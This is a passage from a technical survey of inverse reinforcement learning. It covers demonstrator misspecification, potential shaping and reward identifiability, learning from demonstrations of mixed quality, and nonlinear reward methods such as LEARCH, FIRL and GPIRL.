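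The opposite error is to mistake a good decision for a bad one. A driver who hears the traffic news and avoids the motorway only on jammed mornings is choosing well, but an observer without the news would see someone who takes what looks like the worse route one day in five. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in healthcare, where records may lack something the clinician knew. Their algorithm estimates how much information could be missing, and they tested it on simulated cancer treatment and intensive-care records, among other data.

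### How wrong can the model of the demonstrator be?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which wrong assumptions about the demonstrator are harmless. Suppose a method assumes that the demonstrator uses a rule $f$ to turn a reward into a policy, but the demonstrator actually uses another rule $g$. With unlimited data, the method returns a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. They count the wrong assumption as harmless if $R_h$ and $R^*$ have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter criterion, rank all policies in the same order.

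| Assumed rule | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None; the ranking may be wrong even if the rule is right |
| Action-based softmax | Any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

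The action-based softmax has label bias in the three-path example, but it is robust to more kinds of demonstrator than maximum causal entropy is. Suppose a driver at A in that example takes the road to the fork 55 per cent of the time, because the two paths beyond it are slightly better than path 3, and then picks each branch equally often. The action-based model correctly infers that those two paths are better, by 0.2. Maximum causal entropy predicts that two thirds of trips will take the fork road when all paths are equal, so it wrongly infers from the 55 per cent share that the two paths are worse than path 3, by 0.49.

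None of the three rules tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. For the discount, the reason is potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. If the demonstrator discounts by $\gamma_1$, the additions cancel along every path except for a constant, so behaviour stays the same. If we evaluate the new reward with a discount of $\gamma_2$, they leave

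$$-\Phi(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma_2^t\,(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

With $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2 = 0.01$, a state where $\Phi = 1{,}000$ gains 10 units of reward per visit, before discounting. The recordings fit the old and new rewards equally well, but the two can lead to very different policies under $\gamma_2$. A method that assumes $\gamma_2$ must be wrong about at least one of them.

A nearly correct discount need not give a similar ranking of policies, although Skalse and Abate expected in 2022 that it would. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for opposite rankings. Two rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart. They show that, however small the error in the discount or the dynamics, no method based on the standard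 rules can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

They also consider small errors in the policy itself, such as those from a limited number of recordings. Under any rule that makes behaviour change smoothly with the reward, a tiny error in the policy can produce almost the largest possible error in the reward. A driver who takes the motorway 50.1 per cent of the time behaves almost identically to one who takes it 49.9 per cent of the time, yet they rank the routes in opposite orders. The distance between rewards ignores scale, so mistaking one driver for the other counts as much as it would if their preferences were strong, even though both are nearly indifferent.

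### The case for tolerating a wrong model

These theorems concern the worst case over very large sets of rewards. In the commute example, only one weight was unknown, and the error in the inferred weight was proportional to the driver's error in judging the chance of a jam, at 0.1 per percentage point.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give conditions under which a similar result holds generally. They assume that the data determine a unique $\theta$, and that the log-probability of every action, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$. Then

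$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward parameters. The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, which measures how much the demonstrator's action probabilities $\pi^*$ differ from the assumed ones $\tilde\pi$. Improving the model of the demonstrator therefore lowers the limit on the reward error. Hong and colleagues also show that without such conditions, a small bias in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, though their example works only if the demonstrator deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions.

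The researchers tested the idea on grids and on Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. Ten people played the game, and the researchers trained a policy to copy them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed policy from near-optimal towards the copy of the human players, the error in the inferred reward fell. They found no sign that a small modelling error caused a large reward error.

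Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely determine a unique reward, that Hong and colleagues leave open whether the curvature condition usually holds, and that two rewards can have similar parameters but opposite rankings. The experiments don't resolve the first objection, because each had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. The two sets of results are compatible, because small modelling errors do limited damage when a few well-chosen features leave little room for alternative rewards, but the damage is not limited in this way when every state can have its own reward.

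How much the demonstrator's errors matter also depends on what the reward is used for. Taxi routes and Google Maps trips come from imperfect drivers, yet softmax models predict them well. Rawat and Rust quote a similar assessment of self-driving research, where IRL has "found great success in predicting trajectories". A model that represents a false belief as a preference can still predict well while the belief and the surroundings stay the same, as the commute model did until the toll rose. Skalse and Abate therefore direct their warning at attempts to learn what people want.

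Chan and colleagues show that an imperfect demonstrator can be more informative than an optimal one. They simulated a motorway merge under four possible rewards that differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the demonstration revealed almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.999 with a three-step horizon and 0.35 with a seven-step one.

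This advantage depends on modelling the short-sightedness. When Chan and colleagues assumed a softmax demonstrator with normal foresight, inference could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often gave much better results, so a rough model of a known bias may be enough.

### Using demonstrations of mixed quality

Another approach is to collect information about quality along with the demonstrations. T-REX, which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, uses ranked paths. It fits a reward $r$ so that the better path of each pair tends to have the higher total, with

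$$P(\tau_j \text{ better than } \tau_i) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_j)}}{e^{r(\tau_i)} + e^{r(\tau_j)}}.$$

If higher-ranked routes are always faster, the fitted reward can favour a route faster than any in the data. A follow-up method, D-REX, creates its own rankings by training a policy to copy the demonstrator, adding increasing amounts of noise to the policy and assuming that paths produced with more noise are worse.

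Unranked paths can also help. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, first published in 2015, that adds paths of unknown quality to MaxEnt IRL. The method subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood when the reward gives very different totals to similar paths. It improved on ordinary MaxEnt IRL in a driving task and two grid worlds, but it needs a sensible measure of similarity, and paths unlike the expert's can make the result worse.

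Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a different kind of information, a limit on how bad each demonstrator can be. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varepsilon_k$ be that demonstrator's declared limit. A reward is feasible if

$$\max_d\, r^\top d - r^\top d_k \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

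where the maximum covers every policy. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. With one demonstrator and a limit of zero, the condition says that the demonstrator is optimal, as Ng and Russell assumed.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of feasible rewards can shrink but not grow. Kim and colleagues pick the reward from this set that most favours the average demonstrator over a policy known to be poor, such as random behaviour. They prove that the remaining rewards will make the policy that is best under the true reward nearly optimal if some mixture of demonstrators comes close to that policy and the demonstrators' declared limits are small. A second theorem replaces the closeness condition with a requirement that the demonstrators be varied enough for every seriously wrong reward to violate at least one demonstrator's limit.

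They contrast this with a MaxEnt method that fits one reward to all demonstrators and gives each a fixed level of randomness. Suppose one driver takes the better of two roads 99 per cent of the time, with a declared limit of 0.01, while many others always take the worse road, with a limit of 1. A limit of 1 rules nothing out, so under their approach only the good driver's constraint affects the result. MaxEnt adds up everyone's log-likelihoods, so enough bad drivers will make it favour the worse road. In the proof, the number of bad drivers is chosen after the levels of randomness are fixed. For any given number, treating the bad drivers as random enough would prevent the error.

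The main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the journey. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single portal that no one else knew. The scores below, averaged over 20 maps, measure how far the best policy under the true reward falls short of optimal under the learned reward. A score of 0 is perfect.

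| Demonstrators | Method | Score with 1 demonstrator | Score with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | MaxEnt | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | MaxEnt | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, no demonstrator was close to optimal, yet the feasible-set method combined their separate pieces of knowledge, while MaxEnt barely improved. However, the MaxEnt method may have been at a disadvantage because it used the same level of randomness for every demonstrator. MaxEnt IRL can normally correct a wrong level by rescaling the reward, but here it couldn't because the rewards had to sum to 1.

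Kim and colleagues also used five demonstrators to train a scoring model built on a small language model. Each demonstrator knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the other four. They measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one. With the feasible-set method, this rate rose from 64 per cent with one demonstrator to 75 per cent with five. With MaxEnt, it averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing, because most of the tool calls MaxEnt learned from were wrong.

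The approach depends on the declared limits being true. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose excludes little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, but they leave a more principled method to future work.

### The cost of solving for a policy again and again

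*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most IRL algorithms as repeating two coupled steps, so even with a perfect model of the demonstrator, most methods still need to solve for a policy more than once.

On the Pittsburgh road network, one round of the backward pass covers 900,000 transitions. If the farthest origin is 300 steps from the destination, the pass needs at least 300 rounds, or 270 million calculations. Each destination needs its own pass, and the taxi study had about 1,850 training trips. If all their destinations differ, one update of the weights takes about 500 billion calculations, and 100 updates take 50 trillion.

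For small problems, Kim and colleagues avoid the loop with a linear program that finds the reward and the values of all states together. But the program has one variable for each state and another for each state–action pair, which for Pittsburgh would be about 1.2 million variables with a single destination. For larger problems, they replace the program with neural networks and penalties for violating its constraints.

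Stopping the inner loop early saves time but can distort the reward. If the solver looks only a few steps ahead, the method compares the demonstrator with a short-sighted policy and adjusts the reward to explain a difference that comes from the solver. Assuming the wrong planning horizon for the demonstrator causes the same kind of error. Methods that only partially update the policy between changes to the reward therefore need some way to keep the policy close to the one the current reward implies.

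## Can behaviour determine a single reward?

If we could watch a demonstrator for an unlimited time, we would learn the dynamics and the exact probability of every action in every state. Even if we also knew that the demonstrator chooses optimally, we could still infer very little about the reward. A reward of 1 for each action the demonstrator takes and 0 for any other makes the behaviour optimal, whatever the demonstrator really wants.

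A softmax demonstrator reveals more, because the frequency of an inferior action shows how much worse it is. But *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that the reward remains ambiguous and identified exactly what is missing. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves one unknown for every state.

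### Potential shaping

The unknowns correspond to potential shaping. For a function $h$ of the state, the shaped reward is

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s).$$

The extra terms cancel from one step to the next. An action that leads to $s'$ adds $\gamma h(s')$ to the reward, and the next action subtracts the same amount after discounting.

To prove that shaping preserves the softmax policy, let $Q$ and $V$ solve the soft Bellman equations for $r$, and subtract $h(s)$ from both to get $Q_h$ and $V_h$. These solve the equations for $r_h$, because

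$$r_h(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_h(s')] = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - h(s) = Q_h(s,a),$$

$$\log\sum_a e^{Q_h(s,a)} = V(s) - h(s) = V_h(s).$$

The solution is unique, so the new policy is $e^{Q_h - V_h} = e^{Q - V}$, the same as before.

No other change to the reward has this property if the dynamics, the discount factor and the demonstrator's degree of randomness are known. The softmax formula says that $\log\pi = Q - V$. Substituting the Bellman equation for $Q$ and rearranging gives

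$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Cao and colleagues proved that we can put any function of the state in place of $V$. Each choice gives exactly one reward that produces the policy $\pi$, and the chosen function is that reward's value function. All the rewards that produce $\pi$ are therefore shaped versions of one another.

The simplest choice is $V = 0$, which gives the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This reward fits perfectly, but it is only the log of a cloned policy, so we learn nothing about the demonstrator's aims by computing it.

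### A blocked bridge

Shaping does no harm while the dynamics stay the same. The following example shows what happens when they change. A traveller at A wants to reach a goal beyond B, and can cross a bridge to B, wait, or take a detour to B with a reward of −0.2. Moving from B to the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, and the reward is shaped with $h(B) = 1$ and $h = 0$ elsewhere. The table shows the value of each action when all later choices are optimal.

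| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Value, true reward | Value, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cross the bridge | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A: wait | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A: take the detour | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B: cross to the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: wait | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Shaping leaves the action values at A unchanged and lowers both values at B by 1. The differences between actions within each state stay the same, so the behaviour does too. Shaping only moves the reward one step earlier, from reaching the goal to setting out for B.

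Suppose the bridge is blocked, so that trying to cross leaves the traveller at A. Under the true reward, the detour is worth 0.7 and trying to cross is worth nothing. Under the shaped reward, the detour is also worth 0.7, but each attempt to cross still gives a reward of 0.9, so trying forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. A machine trained on the shaped reward would therefore keep trying to cross and never take the detour.

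The reward $\log\pi$ fails in the same way. For a nearly optimal traveller, $\log\pi$ times the temperature (the scale $\sigma$ of the econometric shocks) is roughly the action's value minus the best value in that state. At A, this difference is 0 for crossing, −0.09 for waiting and −0.2 for the detour. When the bridge is blocked, pushing carries no penalty and the detour carries a penalty of 0.2.

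Both rewards fail because they give credit for attempting to cross, when they should give it for arriving at B. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that adding $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward, where $s'$ is the state actually reached, preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. A failed crossing would then bring no extra reward. But while the bridge is open, every attempt succeeds, so the recordings can't show whether the traveller values the attempt or the arrival.

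### Forecasts that shaping leaves alone

Some forecasts are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite econometric work showing that there are important classes of these forecasts, and the shaping formula makes two easy to find. Removing an action doesn't affect the dynamics of the others, so their shaped rewards still imply the same behaviour as their true rewards. Forecasts also agree when a known amount, such as a new toll, is added to an action's reward, because adding it to the shaped reward gives a shaped version of the new true reward.

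In the bridge example, the shaped reward's prediction depends on how the bridge is blocked. It correctly predicts the detour if a locked gate removes crossing from the list of actions, but if the traveller can still try to cross and stays in place, it predicts that the traveller will keep trying forever.

Shaping also preserves forecasts of how welfare changes when an action is removed, because it lowers the value of each state by $h(s)$ both before and after the removal. For example, closing the bridge with a gate lowers the value of being at A by 0.2 under either reward. But a state's value is not meaningful on its own, since B has value 1 under the true reward and 0 under the shaped one.

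### Assumptions that fix the reward

Econometricians often assume that they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. Shaping with $h$ leaves the anchor action's reward unchanged only if $h(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$ in every state, where $s'$ is the state that follows the anchor action. The largest absolute value of $h$ is then at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $h$ must be zero everywhere, so the reward is unique.

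Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous", and the traveller example shows why. Suppose an analyst uses waiting as the anchor and knows that nothing more happens at the goal. If the analyst correctly sets the reward for waiting to 0 at both A and B, the method recovers the true reward. If they set it to −0.1 at B, the method returns exactly the shaped reward in the table. The error of 0.1 in the anchor causes an error of 0.9 in the reward for crossing the bridge, and the fit is still perfect.

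Some applications have a more natural anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. Readers can always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping, and all rewards after it, to zero. This let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from the wish to find out what happens next.

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Shaping must then add the same amount to every action in a state, which requires every action to lead to the same average $h$. In the bridge problem, waiting at A leads to A and crossing leads to B, so $h(A) = h(B)$. The choice at B similarly gives $h(B) = h(\text{goal})$. So $h$ must be constant, and shaping can only add a constant to the reward. Cao and colleagues give the general condition, and some adversarial methods rely on a similar restriction to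 remove shaping. However, most policies are not consistent with any state-only reward. The traveller's policy isn't, because the traveller prefers the bridge to the detour even though both lead to B.

Linear rewards restrict shaping in a similar way, since a shaped reward is usually not a weighted sum of the chosen features. In the commute example, a reward built from minutes and euros has no term that could add reward just because the driver sets out towards the motorway.

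### Watching in more than one environment

Instead of assuming more about the reward, we can observe it at work under different dynamics. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward but face different dynamics, different discount factors or both. A wrong reward that fits both of them must be a shaped version of the true one in each environment, with potentials $h_1$ and $h_2$ that satisfy

$$\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[h_1(s')] - h_1(s) = \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[h_2(s')] - h_2(s) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

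If only constant functions solve these equations, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proved this, and *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the shaping interpretation.

For the traveller, one recording with the bridge open and one with it blocked together rule out the reward that failed. Waiting at A has the same result in both environments, which forces $h_1(A) = h_2(A)$, and the detour then forces $h_1(B) = h_2(B)$. Crossing leads to B in one environment and to A in the other, so $h(A)$ must equal $h(B)$. If we set $h$ to zero at the goal, the only remaining shaping gives A and B the same potential $c$. This shaping lowers the traveller's total from A by $c$ under every policy, so it doesn't change any choice as long as crossing from B still leads to the goal.

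Observing two demonstrators who discount the future differently can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, even if the dynamics are the same. Cao and colleagues generated a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions and computed the policy for a discount factor of 0.95. They then fitted a reward to it from six random starting points. Each fit reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none recovered the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, all six fits recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. The method requires that both discount factors are known and that the two demonstrators have the same reward.

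Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. For each environment, build a matrix $M_i$ with one row for every state and action. Applied to a potential $h$, the row gives $h(s) - \gamma_i\mathbb{E}_i[h(s')]$. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

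$$\operatorname{rank}\,[M_1 \;\; M_2] = 2|S| - 1.$$

The required rank is $2|S| - 1$, one less than the number of unknown potentials, because the constant remains undetermined. In 100 random problems with 18 states, the rank was 35 every time, as required.

The test always fails when part of the state evolves independently of the demonstrator's actions, as the weather does. A driver may hate rain, but the choice of route doesn't change how much it rains. Adding any function of the weather to the reward therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of demonstrators can determine the reward in such cases, even if each one lives in a different climate.

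This kind of ambiguity may not matter, since a reward can transfer without being unique. Rolland and colleagues also gave a rank test for whether every reward that fits the observed demonstrators produces the right policy in a given new environment. They tried it on a 100-cell grid where a random wind pushes the agent. The wind's direction is part of the state, so the reward is not unique. Yet after observing four demonstrators under different wind patterns, they could train an optimal policy for any other pattern.

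The same held for a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The rank was 552, far below the 799 needed for a unique reward, but the reward still transferred to an environment with much larger productivity shocks. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment made it unique, and the method recovered the exact weights.

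### Deadlines

A known deadline can help distinguish the true reward from the shaped one, as a second environment can. A traveller at A with only one action left considers only the immediate reward. Under the true reward, crossing and waiting are equally good, so a softmax traveller picks them equally often. Under the shaped reward, crossing is better by 0.9, so the traveller crosses more often. Shaping gives some reward earlier and subtracts it later, but the subtraction never happens if time runs out first.

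*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies this case for deterministic moves. If every path starts in the same state, the path formula of MaxEnt IRL applies, so behaviour always determines the paths' total rewards up to a constant. To get the rewards of single actions from these totals, it must be possible to reach every state and action in the same number of steps, and the lengths of the loops must have no common factor above 1.

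Cao and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes and to any known reward at the deadline. They also showed that a deadline of $d + 1$ decisions is long enough if the starting state allows waiting and every other state is at most $d$ deterministic moves away. Three decisions are therefore enough for the traveller.

Random outcomes can still prevent behaviour from revealing anything about the reward. In a counterexample by Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. One state has a reward 10 higher than the rest, but the best policy is to choose actions uniformly at random, as it would be if all states had the same reward.

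### The correction for finite data

The rank condition is either met or not, and it assumes that we know each policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can be met even when a badly wrong reward fits the behaviour almost perfectly.

Their example has a good state with a reward of 1 and a bad state with a reward of 0, with two actions in each. The choice of action has no effect in the first environment, and its only effect in the second is that one action in the bad state raises the chance of staying there by $\beta$. The rank condition holds for any positive $\beta$. But the reversed reward, which is −1 in the good state, fits the first environment's demonstrator exactly and, when $\beta$ is small, the second's almost exactly.

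With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a softmax demonstrator in the bad state chooses the harmful action 49.8 per cent of the time under the true reward and 50.2 per cent under the reversed one. Telling the two rewards apart with 95 per cent reliability takes about 130,000 recorded choices in that state. Mistaking one for the other has an obvious effect in a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in the good state or leave it. There, a softmax agent leaves 34 per cent of the time under the true reward and 64 per cent under the reversed one.

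Cao and colleagues had already warned that their equations could be sensitive to estimation errors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the problem with angles. All the changes that shaping can make to a reward in one environment form a flat subspace, like a plane through the origin. The subspaces of two environments always share the direction of constant rewards. The rank condition requires that they share no other, but they can still lie almost on top of each other. The relevant measure is the second principal angle $\theta$, the smallest angle between them once we set the constant direction aside. If both demonstrators are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then the policy it produces in any new environment is within

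$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma_R\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

of optimal under the true reward, where $\eta$ and $\sigma_R$ are constants that depend on the problem. Halving a small angle makes this bound four times as large. The number of demonstrations their algorithm needs grows as $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$, so keeping the same guarantee takes 16 times as many.

The constants can also make the guarantee useless in practice. For a softmax demonstrator with $\gamma = 0.9$, a temperature of 1 and rewards no larger than 1, one factor in the bound is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. That is a worst case, and their experiments were more encouraging. They learned a reward from two demonstrators on a windy grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, and tested it under a south wind. Stronger winds increased the angle between the two demonstrators' environments, and the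 reward transferred better.

They also found that a reward learned from a single demonstrator in one environment transfers approximately to others with similar dynamics, provided the possible rewards are limited in size. The bridge example shows why this limit matters. Suppose the bridge fails some of the time, instead of being completely blocked, and each failure leaves the traveller at A. Under the true reward, crossing remains the best choice until it fails about 74 per cent of the time. Up to that point, crossing is also the best choice under the shaped reward with $h(B) = 1$, so the shaping does no harm. With $h(B) = -10$, the shaped reward fits the original recordings just as well, but crossing stops being the best choice once it fails more than about 2 per cent of the time.

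## How can the reward be a nonlinear function?

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features rules out many of the shaped rewards that fit the same behaviour, but it also leaves many preferences impossible to represent. Suppose the driver who dislikes only streets that are both narrow and dark has two equally long routes. Route A follows a narrow lit street and then a wide dark one. Route B follows a wide lit street and then a narrow dark one. The driver prefers Route A, but each route has one narrow street and one dark street, so every weighted sum of these two features gives both routes the same score.

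If a narrow dark street reduces this driver's reward by 2 units, the driver, choosing by softmax, takes route A 88 per cent of the time. Linear MaxEnt IRL predicts 50 per cent for any choice of weights. It still matches the driver's feature averages exactly, so the gradient is zero and the fit shows no sign of a problem. A policy that follows the model loses an average of 1 unit of reward per trip, compared with 0.24 for the driver.

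With 20 yes-or-no features, a designer adding such combinations by hand would have to choose among 190 pairs of features and more than a million combinations of values. The methods below learn the combinations from demonstrations. They all assume known dynamics and return a single reward function.

### Boosting and LEARCH

Maximum margin planning compares the demonstrated path with the path a planner chooses, then adjusts the weights on the features. In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues extended it with boosting, which builds a complicated function by adding up many simple ones. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) explain in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this version, MMPBoost, starts with a linear reward. It then trains a classifier to tell the states on the planner's path from those on the demonstrated path, and uses the classifier's output as a new feature.

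Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search* (2009), replaced this with a method they found simpler and more accurate, called LEARCH. It works with costs, which are negative rewards, and changes the cost function directly:

1. Compute the cost $c(f)$ of every step from its features $f$. Subtract the loss for straying from the demonstration, and find the cheapest path.
2. Label the feature vectors on the planner's path +1, because their costs should rise, and those on the demonstrated path −1.
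3. Fit a regression function $h$, such as a small tree or neural network, to these labels.
4. Update the cost function with step size $\alpha$ and return to step 1:

$$c(f) \leftarrow c(f)\,e^{\alpha h(f)}.$$

The exponential keeps every cost positive, as planners such as A* require. The regression extends the corrections to places that neither path visits. Without the regression, the method would change the costs of only the feature vectors that appeared in training. This procedure is a form of functional gradient descent, in which each step adds a function instead of adjusting a fixed list of weights.

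Suppose the demonstration is route A and every street starts with a cost of 1. Subtracting a loss of 1 for each street off route A makes the planner choose route B. The two streets on route B, one wide and lit and the other narrow and dark, get labels of +1, and the two on route A get −1. The best linear fit to these labels is zero everywhere, but a tree that splits on width and then on lighting fits them exactly. A step of size 0.5 raises the cost of each street on route B to 1.65 and lowers the cost of each street on route A to 0.61. Route A now costs 1.21 and route B costs 3.30, or 1.30 after subtracting the loss, so the planner chooses route A and the procedure stops.

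The cost function now gives the right route, but it wrongly penalises wide lit streets as heavily as narrow dark ones because both appear on the only alternative route. Demonstrations on other maps could show that the two kinds of street should have different costs.

Ratliff and colleagues applied LEARCH to walking robots, robotic grasping and an off-road vehicle that drove hundreds of kilometres through natural terrain. They argue that nonlinear cost functions reduce the work of designing features by hand.

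### Building features with regression trees

In 2010, Levine and colleagues introduced an algorithm called FIRL (feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning). It starts with a large collection of simple features, many of them possibly irrelevant, and combines them into logical conjunctions such as "narrow and dark". It alternates between finding a reward and finding features that can express it.

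To find the reward, FIRL treats the value $R(s,a)$ in each state as a separate unknown and solves

$$\min_R \;\lVert R - \operatorname{Proj}_\Phi R\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to the demonstrated actions being optimal under } R.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the current set of features, and $\operatorname{Proj}_\Phi R$ is the weighted sum of those features that is closest to $R$. The optimization is a quadratic program, and the reward it finds departs from such weighted sums only as far as the demonstrations require.

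FIRL then grows a regression tree that predicts $R$ from the simple features. Each branch tests a condition, such as whether a street is dark, and each leaf becomes a new feature that equals 1 for the states that reach it. If a smaller tree fits nearly as well, it replaces the full one. FIRL then feeds the new features back into the quadratic program. For the two-route driver, the tree can give narrow dark streets their own leaf.

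Levine and colleagues compared the algorithms on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. The "lawful" demonstrator in the table drives fast but avoids speeding in the right lane. Mispredictions are the percentage of states where the learned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, and feature distance is how far the policy's feature expectations are from the demonstrator's.

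| Method | Mispredictions | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, starting with one relevant speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's feature matching | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random policy | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

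Boosting by itself did no better than the linear method, and both learned to slow down after a short distance. MMPBoost can add useful features but cannot discard irrelevant ones. Its classifiers also use only the demonstrated path and the planner's path, while FIRL uses every state. When MMPBoost started with one feature known to be relevant, the car's average speed matched the demonstrator's exactly, but the car still sometimes sped in the right lane.

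FIRL's constraints require an optimal demonstrator. When the demonstrator makes a mistake, the algorithm has to find a reward that makes the mistake optimal, and flexible features make such a reward easier to find.

### Gaussian processes

To learn from imperfect demonstrators, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), combined a flexible reward with the softmax policy of MaxEnt IRL. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel says how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. For states with feature vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, they used

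$$k(x_i,x_j) = \beta\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_m \Lambda_m (x_{im}-x_{jm})^2\Big).$$

States with similar features therefore tend to have similar rewards. $\beta$ sets how much rewards vary overall, and $\Lambda_m$ sets how much feature $m$ matters. A feature with $\Lambda_m = 0$ has no effect, so fitting these numbers also selects the relevant features.

The method, GPIRL, stores rewards $u$ at a limited set of feature vectors called inducing points, and computes the reward everywhere else from them:

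$$r = K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u.$$

$K_{uu}$ contains the kernel values between pairs of inducing points, and $K_{ru}$ contains those between all states and the inducing points. Suppose $\beta$ and both feature weights are 1, and the only inducing point is a narrow, dark street with a reward of −2. The formula then gives a reward of −1.21 to a street that is narrow or dark but not both, and −0.74 to a wide, lit one. With an inducing point for each of the four kinds of street, each kind can have its own reward.

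GPIRL chooses $u$, $\beta$ and $\Lambda$ together by maximising

$$\log P(\mathcal D\mid r) \;-\; \tfrac12 u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}u \;-\; \tfrac12\log|K_{uu}| \;+\; \log P(\beta,\Lambda),$$

apart from a constant. The first term is the log-probability of the recorded actions $\mathcal D$ under the softmax policy for $r$. The next two favour rewards that agree with the kernel and kernels that are simple, and the last is a prior on the kernel's settings. The formula uses only the average reward that the Gaussian process predicts at each state and sets the variance around it to zero.

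Let $d_E$ be how often the demonstrator visits each state, and $d_r$ how often the policy for $r$ does. If the recorded outcomes match the dynamics, the gradient for the inducing values is

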